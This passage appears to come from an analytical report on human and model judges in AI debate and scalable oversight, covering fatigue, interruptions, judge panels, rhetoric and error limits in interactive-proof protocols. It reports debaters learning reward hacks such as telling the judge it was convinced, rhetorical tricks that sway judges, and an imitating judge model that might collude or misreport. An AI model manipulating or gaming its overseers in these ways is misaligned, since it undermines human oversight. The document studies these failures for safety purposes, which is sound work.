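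An experiment on choosing between gambles supports this, and its task is closer to weighing evidence. In *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* (Nicholas and Cohen, 2016), 159 students chose among four gambles, each with four payoffs that stayed hidden until the student clicked on them. On half of the trials, the students had to stop for eight seconds to do mental arithmetic or look at rotated letters. They then took longer and looked at more payoffs, as though partly starting again, but their choices were no worse overall. They could look up any payoff they had forgotten, as a judge can reread a transcript. But no one was trying to persuade them to choose a bad gamble, and a judge's breaks can be much longer than eight seconds.

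### Interrupted nurses

A nurse checking a drug label against the doctor's order is doing much the same task as a judge checking a steel grade against a drawing. For *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration*, Prakash, Koczmara and colleagues (2014) built a mock chemotherapy unit in Toronto, where actors played relatives and colleagues. The researchers planted errors for nurses to find and had the actors interrupt some of the checks with questions and requests. The table gives the number of nurses who missed each planted error.

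| Check | Uninterrupted (18 nurses) | Interrupted (same 18) | Interrupted, with new procedures (19 others) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the drug | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Dose | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Volume in the syringe | 9 | 16 | 11 |
| Volume set on the pump | 10 | 17 | 11 |
| Patient's identity | 7 | 6 | 6 |

Interruptions clearly hurt performance on the two volume checks but made no statistically significant difference to the other three. The experiment had so few nurses that it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Half the nurses failed to notice an underfilled syringe even when nobody disturbed them, so preventing interruptions alone would not have made that check reliable.

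For the four checks on the drug, the new procedures were a transparent booth around the computer, a fixed order of work, and software that required each check and showed which ones the nurse had finished. Misses on the volume checks fell to about the level of the uninterrupted nurses. Both groups faced the same interruptions, so the improvement did not come from fewer interruptions. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the display reminded nurses of what they still had to do. But they tested the procedures as a package and trained the second group for half an hour beforehand, so the other procedures or the training may explain some of the improvement. For the identity check, the new procedure only required nurses to read the details aloud, which made no difference.

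Evidence from working hospitals is less consistent. Westbrook, Woods and colleagues (2010), in *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration errors*, observed 98 nurses in Sydney giving 4,271 doses. In their statistical analysis, each interruption was associated with 12.7 per cent more clinical errors, and the estimated risk of a major error rose from 2.3 per cent with no interruptions to 4.7 per cent with four. The raw counts show a less clear pattern. Nurses made at least one clinical error in 25.3 per cent of uninterrupted administrations and 38.9 per cent of those with three interruptions, but the figure for all interrupted administrations works out at 24.7 per cent, slightly below the uninterrupted rate. Complicated drugs may also take longer to give, which leaves more time for interruptions and more chances to make a mistake.

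A randomised trial in four French hospitals found no link between interruptions and medication errors. In *Effectiveness of a 'do not interrupt' vest intervention to reduce medication errors*, Berdot, Vilfaillot and colleagues (2021) gave nurses in 14 units a vest with a request not to disturb them and compared them with nurses in 15 units without vests. The error rate was 7.09 per cent with vests and 6.23 per cent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The vests did not clearly reduce interruptions, so the trial cannot show how reducing them would affect errors.

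These studies support the limited conclusion that interruptions do the most harm when people have to remember their place in a task and nothing in front of them shows it. A judge in a long free-text debate or consultancy faces this problem unless the protocol provides a record. A judge who only has to look up the steel grade for step 618 can repeat the lookup after an interruption.

### Reviews split from the start

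Amplification avoids handing over a half-finished review by giving each worker a subquestion small enough to finish in one sitting. Its supporters hoped that enough of these workers, each working briefly, could match one person thinking for a very long time. Ought, a research organisation, tested parts of this idea with people between 2018 and 2020.

Ought (2018) described Relay, a short exploratory project that used a web app to find out how people divide up a problem when they don't have to use a tree of questions and answers. Participants each had about ten minutes on a maths or programming problem and left notes for the next person. Some spent their turn tidying the notes and setting out next steps. Writing a fast test for prime numbers was one subtask that suited the format, since a newcomer could do it in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. The groups generally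 found the problems hard to solve, and it was unclear why. The trials were too informal to count as evidence against splitting work up, but they illustrate how handovers reduce working time, because each newcomer spent part of a very short turn catching up.

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) describes a later, more formal experiment. An expert read a whole film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. Another expert added quotations meant to rebut each step. Judges evaluated individual steps without seeing the review or the rest of the argument. One judge might estimate how likely a subclaim was to be true given its quotations, while another estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were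 true. At least four people judged each step, and the method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

The analysis covered 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. The method's settings determine how to combine several people's estimates of a step and how high the combined estimate must be for the step to pass. At the best settings, the method accepted 10 of the true claims and one of the false ones, a false rejection rate of 58 per cent and a false acceptance rate of 4 per cent. But the researchers chose those settings after seeing the results. With another reasonable choice, the method accepted half of the true claims and about a third of the false ones. The settings mattered so much because the judges disagreed widely about the same steps.

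The mistakes show what judges miss when they see only a fragment. One false claim was that a film featured "a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which could describe teenagers or immature adults. Readers of the full review could tell they were adults, partly because one had graduated from college, but the clues were too scattered for the expert writing the rebuttal to fit into a short quotation. In eight of the nine false acceptances that Ought examined, judges had failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing, which is hard to notice in a fragment because the evidence might be somewhere else.

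Splitting the two-level arguments also required many judgements, 1,552 in total or about 32 per claim. Ought tested a version without subclaims, in which judges saw the main claim beside the quotations. That version took about seven judgements per claim, but the results don't show whether the longer version was more accurate. No one judged a whole two-level argument in one sitting, so the experiment could not compare many short reviews with one long one.

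The research group EleutherAI later had the language model GPT-3 split up arithmetic problems that it could not otherwise solve. This tested splitting work among calls to a model, not among people, who can tire or misread notes. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues still cited Ought's 2020 experiment when they discussed the drawbacks of splitting a review.

### Can many short reviews replace one long one?

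The disagreement is mostly about whether hard questions can be split into parts that can be checked separately. Checking 1,000 steps for arithmetic errors can be split this way, because each error is visible within a single step. But suppose step 210 reduces the wind load on a bridge because hills shelter it, and step 840 reduces the load again for the same reason. Each step looks sensible by itself, and only a judge who sees both will notice that the shelter has been counted twice. Sceptics of amplification expect many important errors to be like this. They also doubt that a person can understand a new problem in ten minutes, however good the notes are.

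Defenders of the method reply that understanding a problem can itself be done in small steps, with one worker asking what the argument assumes about wind and another comparing the answers. They add that such a tree might need thousands of workers, with software or models doing much of the splitting, so they consider a handful of volunteers failing to solve hard maths problems only weak evidence against the method. This makes the claim hard to test, because almost any failure could be blamed on a tree that was too small.

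Unlike basic amplification, debate can partly address the wind example. An opponent who has read the whole argument can put steps 210 and 840 side by side, so the judge needs to read only those two. This works only if the opponent finds the pair and the format allows it to present both. Ought's format let rebutters quote but not explain themselves, and Ought proposed changing that.

### Remedies and their costs

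The simplest remedy is a written record of what each side has conceded, what remains in dispute and which checks have passed. The nurses' display is the best evidence for it, although it comes from a different kind of work. A judge who spends two minutes on notes for every 20-minute debate can hear 21 debates in an eight-hour day instead of 24. Mistakes in the record also pass to the next judge. If the first judge wrongly notes that the client never signed revision C, the next has little reason to check the approval sheet. Noting the source of each fact makes rechecking easier, but rechecking still takes time.

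In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges recorded a probability for each answer at every turn, along with any comments for the debaters. These notes would help a judge who returns after a break. A successor might do better to see only the comments, because the probabilities could sway them before they have read the arguments.

Freezing the claims before a break stops a debater from quietly changing its position while the judge is away. In the protocol of Zhang and colleagues, the claim under review stays the same throughout. They also prove that their limit on false acceptance holds no matter when the review stops, so a break does not by itself invalidate the evidence already collected. The proof assumes limits on checking errors, and these must still hold when the judge or a successor resumes. In free-text debate, freezing the claims can prevent honest debaters from correcting mistakes.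 Allowing clearly marked corrections would reduce this problem.

Starting again from the beginning is safer for a successor, who then relies on nobody's notes. The cost grows quickly with the length of the review. Suppose interruptions come at random, λ per minute on average, and each one forces a restart. The expected working time to finish a review that needs *T* uninterrupted minutes is

(e^(λ*T*) − 1) / λ.

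If interruptions come every 20 minutes on average and each one forces a restart, a two-minute check takes an average of 2.1 minutes, a 20-minute debate takes 34, and an hour-long review takes more than six hours. These figures exclude the time taken by the interruptions themselves. Restarting also needs a rule about who can call for it, because a judge who may restart at will could keep restarting until the debate comes out as expected. A judge who has already heard half the debate does not start fresh, and the order in which the debaters speak can affect the verdict.

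When checks are short and self-contained, an interrupted judge loses little work by starting again and has little to hand over. Such checks suit questions like the grade of steel, which a judge can settle from one document. They work poorly when the error lies in how the parts fit together, as with the wind load, or when the judge has to notice that something is missing.

### When a break helps

Breaks can also make people more accurate. Besides reversing a decline in vigilance, an interruption may make people more alert or lead them to change how they work. In *Brief Lags in Interrupted Sequential Performance*, Altmann and Trafton (2015) used the UNRAVEL task again, inserting a blank one-second pause after about half of the steps, chosen at random. The 150 participants kept their place better after the pauses. Altmann and Trafton explain this with a model in which the pause makes the memory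 of the latest step stand out from earlier ones. In the earlier experiment, a slightly longer interruption filled with typing had hurt performance. What the judge does during a break may therefore matter as much as its length, though neither experiment tested rest breaks longer than a few seconds.

An experiment could separate the benefit of rest from the harm of losing track of the argument. Judges would work for two hours and then hear one more debate. One group would start it immediately, another would rest for ten minutes first, and a third would rest for ten minutes halfway through. In the second half of the debate, the organisers would plant some false statements that a judge could catch by checking a single document, and others that a judge could catch only by remembering a concession from the first half. If rest restores attention, both rested groups should catch more of the statements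 that can be checked against a document than the unrested group does. If a break also makes judges lose track of the argument, the group that rested halfway through should miss more of the contradicted concessions than the group that rested beforehand. Giving half of each group a written record would show how many of these additional misses a record prevents.

The experiment would be feasible. Each group would need about 200 debates on false claims to give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in false acceptance from 10 to 20 per cent. That figure doesn't allow for dividing the groups to test the record. At 20 minutes each, the 600 debates across three groups would take 200 hours of judging, plus the two hours of work before each debate. Michael and colleagues collected 413 debates and consultancies with 19 people in about six months.

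## How far a judge's verdict can be believed

Someone who hears that a judge has accepted the bridge argument still has to decide how strongly to believe it. That depends on how likely the argument was to be sound before the review (*p*), how often the judge accepts sound arguments (*a*) and how often the judge accepts unsound ones (*f*). By Bayes' rule, the probability that an accepted claim is true is

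*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose half the claims a judge sees are true. If the judge accepts 90 per cent of true claims and 10 per cent of false ones in the morning, a claim accepted then is 90 per cent likely to be true. If the judge accepts 80 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones by late afternoon, an accepted claim is only about 73 per cent likely to be true. These rates are made up, since nobody appears to have measured how debate judges' error rates change over a day.

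The *credibility* of a verdict is how much it should change a reasonable person's belief in the claim. An acceptance multiplies the odds that the claim is true by *a*/*f*, so its credibility depends on this ratio. In the example, the ratio is 9 in the morning and 2.7 in the afternoon. A judge who accepts everything has a ratio of 1, so the acceptances carry no information, even if nearly all the accepted claims are true. The probability that an accepted claim is true also depends on the starting odds. If one argument in ten is sound, an acceptance raises the probability to 50 per cent in the morning and 23 per cent in the afternoon.

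Fatigue can make a judge's acceptances less reliable and rejections more reliable. In the earlier signal detection example, the judge's *d′* stays the same but the judge is more reluctant to call a step wrong in the afternoon. If half the steps are faulty, the chance that an accepted step is sound falls from 82 to 76 per cent, while the chance that a rejected step is faulty rises from 89 to 93 per cent. If fatigue mainly works this way, an organisation with little time for rechecking should spend it on steps accepted late in the day.

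An oversight system can allow for a judge's fatigue only if it records when each verdict was given. For example, a judge might accept 90 per cent of true claims and 10 per cent of false ones in the morning, but 80 and 30 per cent in the afternoon. If half the claims are true and half the verdicts come from each session, a claim accepted at an unrecorded time is 81 per cent likely to be true. That figure is too low for claims accepted in the morning and too high for those accepted in the afternoon.

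### When more judges help

If three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority verdict is right 89.6 per cent of the time. All three are right in 51.2 per cent of cases, and exactly two are right in 38.4 per cent. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is right 80 per cent of the time, the same as a single judge.

Real judges probably fall between these extremes, in which case a larger panel can do worse than a single judge. Suppose each judge is right on 95 per cent of ordinary claims but 35 per cent of misleading ones, and a quarter of claims are misleading. Each judge is then right 80 per cent of the time overall. A majority of three is right 81.5 per cent of the time, far short of the 89.6 per cent expected if their errors were independent. A very large panel is right on almost every ordinary claim and wrong on almost every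 misleading one, so it is right about 75 per cent of the time. Debaters who know which claims are misleading can also steer the dispute towards them, where one judge is right 35 per cent of the time and a majority of three 28 per cent.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgements about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5 debated each topic, defending opposing statements in three short turns each. The researchers then grouped individual verdicts and calculated that a majority vote would have been right 43.1 per cent of the time before the debate and 62.5 per cent afterwards. When they gave more weight to confident judges, the figures were 45.8 and 65.3 per cent.

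Most of that gain comes from the debate, after which individual judges in the same data were right 61.3 per cent of the time. The simple vote added about one percentage point to that, and the weighted vote about four. A majority of three independent judges with the same individual accuracy would be right about 67 per cent of the time. The simple vote may have fallen short of this because the judges shared errors, though in a sample of this size the difference could be chance. Accuracy barely changed when judges discussed the case after the debate, going from 63.0 per cent before the discussion to 62.2 per cent after it.

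Carro and colleagues also tested panels of language models, instructing some judges to hold a correct general belief about the topic and others a mistaken one. When every judge was a copy of the same model, enlarging the panel from three to seven raised the majority's accuracy from 53.8 to 56.3 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. After discussion, the accuracy of seven-judge panels drawn from different models rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent, while that of panels of identical models fell from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent. For models, variety among the judges mattered more than their number. The same may hold for people, but the human experiment did not vary the diversity of the judges.

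Fatigue could be one source of shared error if every judge on a long shift becomes reluctant to find fault. Staggering the shifts would make judges less likely to be tired at the same time, but it would not correct a misunderstanding they all already shared.

The stability guarantee in the prover-estimator protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues uses a majority vote over supposedly independent pieces of evidence for each subclaim. They acknowledged that querying the judge cannot establish that the evidence is independent. For example, five drawings that all copy the steel grade from one mistaken table provide only one piece of evidence. A forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, examines this limitation. The post's author, who does not work on debate protocols, says that no specialist has checked the analysis.

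### Rhetoric that moves judges

A judge's systematic errors matter more if debaters can exploit them. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) at Brown University tested whether they can by generating debates about four detective stories with known solutions. One language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each gave an account of the facts, then an argument, then a rebuttal. A judge who had not read the story then decided who was guilty.

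The researchers wrote one ordinary debate for each of four stories. They then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to use a rhetorical technique, leaving the other side's words unchanged. They did this with four techniques, for each side of each story, and wrote two versions each time. This produced 64 manipulated debates, or 68 including the ordinary ones. They recruited 400 people online and excluded 31 who failed a check on the story or read too fast. Each of the remaining 369 judged one debate and could earn a 50-cent bonus for identifying the culprit.

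Across the four techniques, judgements shifted by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using the technique, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.9 to 14.2. In the fitted model, judges chose the first speaker 69.3 per cent of the time when that speaker used the technique and 52.0 per cent when the opponent did. The 8.6-point shift is half of that difference.

| Technique | What the debater did | Shift towards that side (percentage points) | 95% interval |
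|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Built later arguments around the facts in its opening | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Relied on flawed reasoning, such as a false choice between two options | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Used legal or technical language that added no substance | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Argued at greater length, with an extra supporting reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

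No technique had a statistically significant effect by itself, and the experiment could not show that any of them worked better than the others. The verbosity estimate is also hard to interpret, because judges may have responded to the extra reason as well as to the extra words.

In the ordinary debates, 70.8 per cent of judges chose the first speaker. The share was 66.9 per cent when the first speaker used a rhetorical technique and 49.7 per cent when the second speaker did. These figures suggest that the rhetoric helped only the second speaker, but just 72 people judged ordinary debates, so the 70.8 per cent figure could easily be off by ten points. The comparison between the two groups that saw a technique used is more reliable because each had nearly 150 judges.

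Judges identified the culprit only slightly more than half the time, in ordinary and manipulated debates alike. The researchers applied the manipulations equally to true and false accusations, so average accuracy did not fall. Training might produce more manipulation in favor of false answers, since a debater who must defend one has more reason to rely on rhetoric. The low accuracy also reflects the choice of stories and suspects, as the researchers picked the innocent suspect whom readers of each mystery had most often thought guilty.

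Speaking order appeared to matter more than rhetoric, but its effect can't be separated from differences between the stories. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. That side spoke first in every debate about two of the stories and second in every debate about the other two, and some stories may have been harder than others. Among judges who explained their decisions, accuracy ranged from 29 per cent on one story to 72 per cent on another.

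There is slight evidence that difficulty is not the whole explanation. Six language models also judged the ordinary debates. They were right in 5 of 12 verdicts on the two stories where the culprit's accuser spoke first, and in 8 of 12 on the two where the accuser spoke second. So the second pair of stories was not obviously harder for models, though it may have been for people. Running each debate in both orders, with different judges, would separate the effect of speaking order from that of difficulty.

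Recognising a manipulation might protect a judge. The 30 per cent of judges who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the others. But Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, and people who had already decided against a side may have been more willing to call it biased. Prior familiarity with the technique did not help. Judges also could not reliably tell when manipulation was present, as 55 per cent reported bias in the manipulated debates and 49 per cent in the ordinary ones.

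The study shows that rhetoric can sway people judging AI debates, but it may overstate the effect of typical rhetoric. Before recruiting anyone, the researchers tested each manipulated debate on the six model judges and kept it only if it moved at least one towards the manipulated side and none away. They regenerated the rest. The study also used only four stories, so the size of the shift could be quite different on other material. Because everyone judged a single short debate, the study provides no evidence on fatigue. Tired judges might rely more on fluency and length, but testing that would require giving judges such debates both early and late in a long session.

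Liu and colleagues told their debaters which techniques to use, but debaters could learn techniques through training that nobody thought to test. In the experiments reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a language model judged the debates used for training, and its verdicts matched the truth less closely as training went on. A deliberately weakened judge started out less accurate and got worse at a similar rate when the answering system had an extra turn to rebut its critic, which partly made up for the judge's weakness. When no critic took part, the answering system learned tricks such as announcing that the judge was convinced.

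No one has repeated this with human judges, but it matters for anyone using Bayes' rule. An organisation that measures its judges' acceptance rates before training the debaters and applies the same rates afterwards will probably trust the verdicts too much, because the debaters have changed. It would have to measure the rates again on debates from the trained systems.

### Letting a debater overrule the judge

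Adding judges doesn't remove the errors they share, so another approach is to design a debate that still works when some human answers are wrong. Geoffrey Irving of UK AISI sets out such a design in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). The design is theoretical, and he presents it as unfinished.

Irving starts from an ideal review that asks people about every relevant point, which would take far too long. Debate is a faster way to reach the same answer. If people are systematically wrong on some questions, the ideal review must reach its answer through other questions. Irving assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction, ε, of the questions they might face, but that nobody knows which ones.

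The first system argues that a statement is true, and the second tries to defeat it. Before the debate, the second system may mark up to a fraction ε of the possible questions. Whenever a person is asked a marked question during the debate, the second system can replace the person's answer with any answer it chooses.

Letting the second system replace people's answers, up to a limit, protects against false claims because a capable system can mark exactly the questions that people get wrong and supply the right answers. It can also abuse this power by replacing correct answers with wrong ones. If both systems have unlimited computing power, the first can win only if it has an argument that survives any set of wrong answers within the limit.

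Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions about the bridge and ε is 1 per cent, so the second system can overrule ten answers. If the argument that the bridge is safe depends on one lookup of the steel grade, the second system can overrule that answer and win, even if the bridge is safe. If 21 independent documents record the grade and the argument uses the majority answer, ten false answers cannot change the outcome. The design therefore reduces false acceptances but can also reject true claims that have little evidence.

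Nobody could write out the full list of marked questions for a realistic debate. Irving proposes saving a copy of the second system at the start, which he calls Cliff, and asking it whether to mark each question that comes up. The organisers reset Cliff after each answer so that it cannot change its policy during the debate. To enforce the limit, they put a random sample of questions to Cliff and count how many it marks, which takes no human time. In the debate that follows, the second system can overrule an answer only if Cliff has marked the question.

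Irving points out several gaps. Cliff has to work out in advance which answers to distrust, and this might be very hard. Building its policy during the debate is difficult too, because separate branches of an argument can depend on the same human answers. Systems with limited computing power can only allow for sets of errors that they can describe efficiently.

A more basic problem is which questions the fraction ε is measured over. People might be wrong on 1 per cent of the questions they normally meet, yet trained debaters could steer most disputes towards that 1 per cent. Measuring errors on the questions debaters raise avoids this mismatch, and the organisers can observe those questions. They would still need grounds for believing that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

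Readers of the proposal asked how anyone could measure ε when many of the questions have no independently known answer. One suggestion in reply was to have larger teams of experts spend more time on a sample and treat their answers as more accurate. That would catch mistakes caused by haste or ignorance, but not those that experts share. Another was to raise ε until the systems stop being useful and then lower it slightly. The respondent conceded that this sets the limit by what is competitive, not by what is safe.

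Another objection is that the second system may have too much power over any single case. If the possible questions cover every bridge in the country, those about one bridge are a tiny fraction of the total. Once the second system knows which bridge is in dispute, it could mark all the questions about that bridge and defeat almost any claim about it that depends on human answers. Measuring ε only over questions about the bridge in dispute would limit this power, but the organisers would need an estimate of human error for each case.

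Irving's model also assumes that a person's answer depends only on the question, perhaps with some randomness. To allow for fatigue, the organisers could treat the same question asked at nine o'clock and at five as two different questions, and the second system could mark the late ones. But if a judge is unreliable in the last hour of an eight-hour day, that hour accounts for an eighth of the judge's answers. Ending the judge's day an hour earlier would be simpler than letting the second system overrule an eighth of all answers, which would defeat many sound arguments.

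### What the safety case requires of human input

In the safety case sketch from UK AISI, a model that imitates human judges decides most of the debates. Systematic error must therefore be limited both in the human answers, compared with reality, and in the model's answers, compared with the human ones. The first limit is needed because even a model that copies a judge perfectly would reproduce the judge's biases.

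For the first requirement, the sketch suggests trial debates in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can compare verdicts with known answers. It lists three weaknesses in this evidence. People who judge well in mathematics may not judge well where answers are harder to verify. In those fields, researchers can look for known biases but may miss unknown ones. Nobody has established how much systematic error would be acceptable. The Brown study illustrates the second weakness, because it tested only biases the researchers had already identified.

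UK AISI hopes to keep human bias low by limiting the system to AI research questions that involve no value judgements, though it expects reasoning failures to remain. For the second requirement, it mainly worries that the imitating model might deliberately misreport human judgement, perhaps by colluding with the system under training. Tests could provide evidence against this by showing that the model is unable to deceive, but a model capable enough to be a good judge might not pass them.

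Replacing people with a model removes fatigue from the later verdicts, but not from the human answers used to train the model. If people gave many of those answers late in long sessions, the model may copy the habits of tired judges whenever it gives a verdict. The sketch does not address this. Recording the time of each human answer would at least let developers train one model on early answers and another on late ones, and see where their verdicts differ.

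Shared error also weakens the sketch's final safeguard, which accepts a research paper only if it survives all of a set number of debates. If a false paper has a 10 per cent chance of surviving each of five independent debates, it has a 1 in 100,000 chance of surviving all five. But if it survives by exploiting a weakness of the imitating model, it may be as likely to survive all five as to survive one.

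### Measuring judgement and confidence over a session

The two studies of human debate judges disagree about how far judges' confidence can help organisers choose which verdicts to send for a second review. In the data from Carro and colleagues, 61.3 per cent of all verdicts were accurate, compared with 75.0 per cent of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only 27.6 per cent of verdicts reached that level of confidence. In the Brown study, which used detective stories, judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. The stories may have contained clues that pointed convincingly to the wrong person, so that misled judges felt sure. Whatever the reason, high confidence may be a useful sign of accuracy on one kind of question but not on another.

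One proposal for debate experiments would separately measure how well judges tell true claims from false ones and how well their confidence tracks that ability. Judges would rate the truth of each subclaim and their confidence in that rating, then choose a winner and rate their confidence in that choice. Each debate would supply many small measurements instead of only a winner.

The first measure is *d′*, calculated as before from hits and false alarms. The second, *meta-d′*, is the *d′* that would produce the judge's observed confidence ratings if those ratings made full use of the evidence behind the verdict. The ratio of *meta-d′* to *d′* is 1 when confidence is as informative as it should be. The proposal treats a ratio of about 0.8 as good and anything below 0.5 as poor.

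Suppose two judges each rule on 100 subclaims, get 80 right and feel sure about 60 of their verdicts. The first is right on 57 of the 60 sure verdicts and 23 of the 40 unsure ones. The second is right on 48 of the sure verdicts and 32 of the unsure ones, which is 80 per cent whether the judge felt sure or not. Sending the first judge's unsure verdicts to a colleague would cover 17 of that judge's 20 mistakes, while doing the same for the second judge would cover only 8 of 20.

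Repeating both measurements over a session would show how fatigue affects each. If *d′* falls and judges also become less confident in the verdicts that turn out wrong, tired judges know when they are struggling, and a rule that lets them hand off a case could work. If *d′* falls while confidence stays high, such a rule would miss the errors, and weighting votes by confidence would give tired judges too much influence. If neither *d′* nor the ratio changes but judges flag fewer claims, they have become more reluctant to find fault.

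To measure this, organisers could give each judge subclaims with known answers in the first hour of a session and again in the seventh, randomly assigning subclaims to each hour. Judges may improve with practice, which could hide fatigue, so a comparison group would start work in the afternoon. The earlier calculation by Gan and Gan implies that a test with 50 judges, each rating 20 faulty and 20 sound subclaims at both times, would have about an 84 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent loss in *d′*. The chance would be somewhat lower if judges tire at different rates. Measuring changes in *meta-d′* would probably take more judges, because *meta-d′* also depends on how people use the confidence scale.

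## How checking errors build up over many rounds

An organisation that had measured its judges' execution reliability would still have to work out how often a review made of several checks reaches the wrong verdict. Zhang and colleagues prove limits on both kinds of error for a judge who questions one AI system, as in a consultancy, and sometimes carries out a check wrongly. These limits depend on assumptions about certain probabilities, which nobody has measured in people.

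The same research group started with a simpler model. Zhang and Sedoc (2025), in *Human-LLM Deliberation as an Interactive Zero-knowledge Proof Protocol*, treated the conversation as an *interactive proof*, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) give the error limits for this model in *Trust but Verify*. If a true claim draws a further challenge with probability *p* in each round, the chance that the judge has still not accepted it after *T* rounds is at most *p*^*T*. If a false claim passes one round with probability *q*, it passes all *T* rounds with probability at most *q*^*T*. When *p* and *q* are both one half, ten rounds limit each error probability to about 1 in 1,000. In this model, more rounds always help, and fatigue appears only as a "fatigue limit", the round at which an undecided review ends in rejection.

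That result holds only if the judge never rejects a true claim by mistake. If judges can make mistakes, such as checking a claim against last year's drawings, each extra round gives a true claim another chance to be wrongly rejected, so a longer review may be worse than a shorter one.

### The two error limits

In one round of the bridge review, the judge might ask the system which grade of steel step 618 uses and check the answer against the latest drawings. Three probabilities describe such a round.

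The quantity *q* belongs to the check itself. It is the highest probability with which a false claim passes a check that the judge carries out correctly. A flawless lookup can still have a high *q*, because the drawings may confirm step 618 while the error sits in step 840. The letter *c* stands for the judge's execution reliability, or strictly for a lower limit on it. Finally, *a* is a lower limit on the probability that the system, when the claim is true, gives an adequate response, meaning one that is truthful and complete enough to pass a correctly executed check. (In the previous section, *a* stood for the rate at which a judge accepts sound arguments.)

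For some checks, *q* can be derived mathematically. A judge can test whether an AI system has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly by drawing a random list of zeros and ones, multiplying both sides of the equation by it and comparing the results. If the system's product is wrong anywhere, at least half of all such lists produce a mismatch, so *q* is one half whatever answer the system gives.

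A false claim fails a round whenever the judge executes the check correctly and the check exposes the error. This happens with probability at least *c*(1 − *q*), so the claim passes with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). To win acceptance, it has to pass every round. If *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on are the judge's reliability in successive rounds, the probability of false acceptance after *n* rounds is at most

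(1 − *c*₁(1 − *q*)) × (1 − *c*₂(1 − *q*)) × … × (1 − *c*ₙ(1 − *q*)).

A true claim is certain to pass a round in which the system responds adequately and the judge executes the check correctly. The probability of true acceptance is therefore at least

*a*₁*c*₁ × *a*₂*c*₂ × … × *a*ₙ*c*ₙ.

Each round's limits must hold whatever happened in earlier rounds, including unnoticed mistakes, but the rounds don't have to be independent.

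Both products shrink as *n* grows, so a target for false acceptance sets a minimum review length and a target for false rejection sets a maximum. If the minimum exceeds the maximum, the theorems cannot guarantee both targets at any length, although a particular review might still meet them in practice.

Of the two products, the false-acceptance limit counts every botched check as a pass, while the true-acceptance limit counts every one as a failure. One reading of the vigilance experiments is that tiredness makes judges reluctant to find fault. Such a judge would come close to the false-acceptance limit but reject far fewer true claims than the true-acceptance limit allows.

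### How long a review can be

The paper's main numerical example sets *q* at 0.20 and *a* at 1, so the system always responds adequately. The judge's reliability starts at 98.5 per cent and falls by 0.1 percentage points each round. The targets are at most 10 per cent false acceptance and 20 per cent false rejection, with a budget of 14 rounds.

One check is not enough, because a false claim could pass it up to 21.2 per cent of the time. Two checks lower that limit to 4.5 per cent. The chance of accepting a true claim then declines slowly, staying above 80 per cent through the eleventh check, so debates of 2 to 11 checks qualify. In a variation on the paper's example, where reliability falls by a full percentage point each round, only debates of 2 to 5 checks qualify.

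| Checks | False acceptance at most (slow decline) | True acceptance at least (slow decline) | False acceptance at most (fast decline) | True acceptance at least (fast decline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.2% | 98.5% | 21.2% | 98.5% |
| 2 | 4.5% | 96.9% | 4.7% | 96.0% |
| 5 | 0.04% | 91.8% | 0.06% | 83.6% |
| 6 | 0.01% | 89.9% | 0.02% | 78.2% |
| 11 | under 0.001% | 80.1% | under 0.001% | 47.4% |
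| 12 | under 0.001% | 78.0% | under 0.001% | 41.5% |

The faster decline hardly changes false acceptance, because each correct check catches at least four in five false claims and most of the reduction comes from two checks. Its main effect is that the judge rejects more true claims. In the slow case, the eleven-check review is only barely workable. If the judge started at 98.4 per cent, the longest workable review would have ten checks.

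These calculations cover tiredness that builds up within one review, but a judge may already be tired at the start. At a steady 95 per cent reliability, lengths from 2 to 4 qualify. At a steady 80 per cent, the made-up late-afternoon figure from the first section, no length qualifies, because the judge needs three checks to bring false acceptance below 10 per cent, yet even two could reject 36 per cent of true claims. On these assumptions, a short review at the end of the day is worse than a long one in the morning.

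Weaker checks narrow the range by raising the minimum number of checks. Suppose a correctly executed check catches only one false claim in five, so *q* is 0.80. With the slow decline, the judge needs 11 checks to meet the false-acceptance target, which is also the most the judge can run while meeting the false-rejection target. With the fast decline, the judge needs 12 checks, and a review of that length could reject more than half of true claims.

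The round budget is a crude way to represent fatigue, since judges tire gradually rather than working normally for 14 rounds and then stopping. An organisation that set a budget of 14 and assumed a constant reliability of 98.5 per cent would expect a 14-check review to accept at least 81 per cent of true claims. With the slow decline, that minimum is only 74 per cent. Clarifying questions use up rounds and also tire the judge before later checks. If a judge with the faster decline asks ten of them before making the two checks, the lower limit on true acceptance drops from 96 to 77 per cent.

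Longer reviews can reduce reliability even when nobody is tired, because they leave less effort for each check. The paper represents this with the formula

*c* = *f*(*e*, *ξ*) × exp(−*ℓ* / *r*(*ξ*)),

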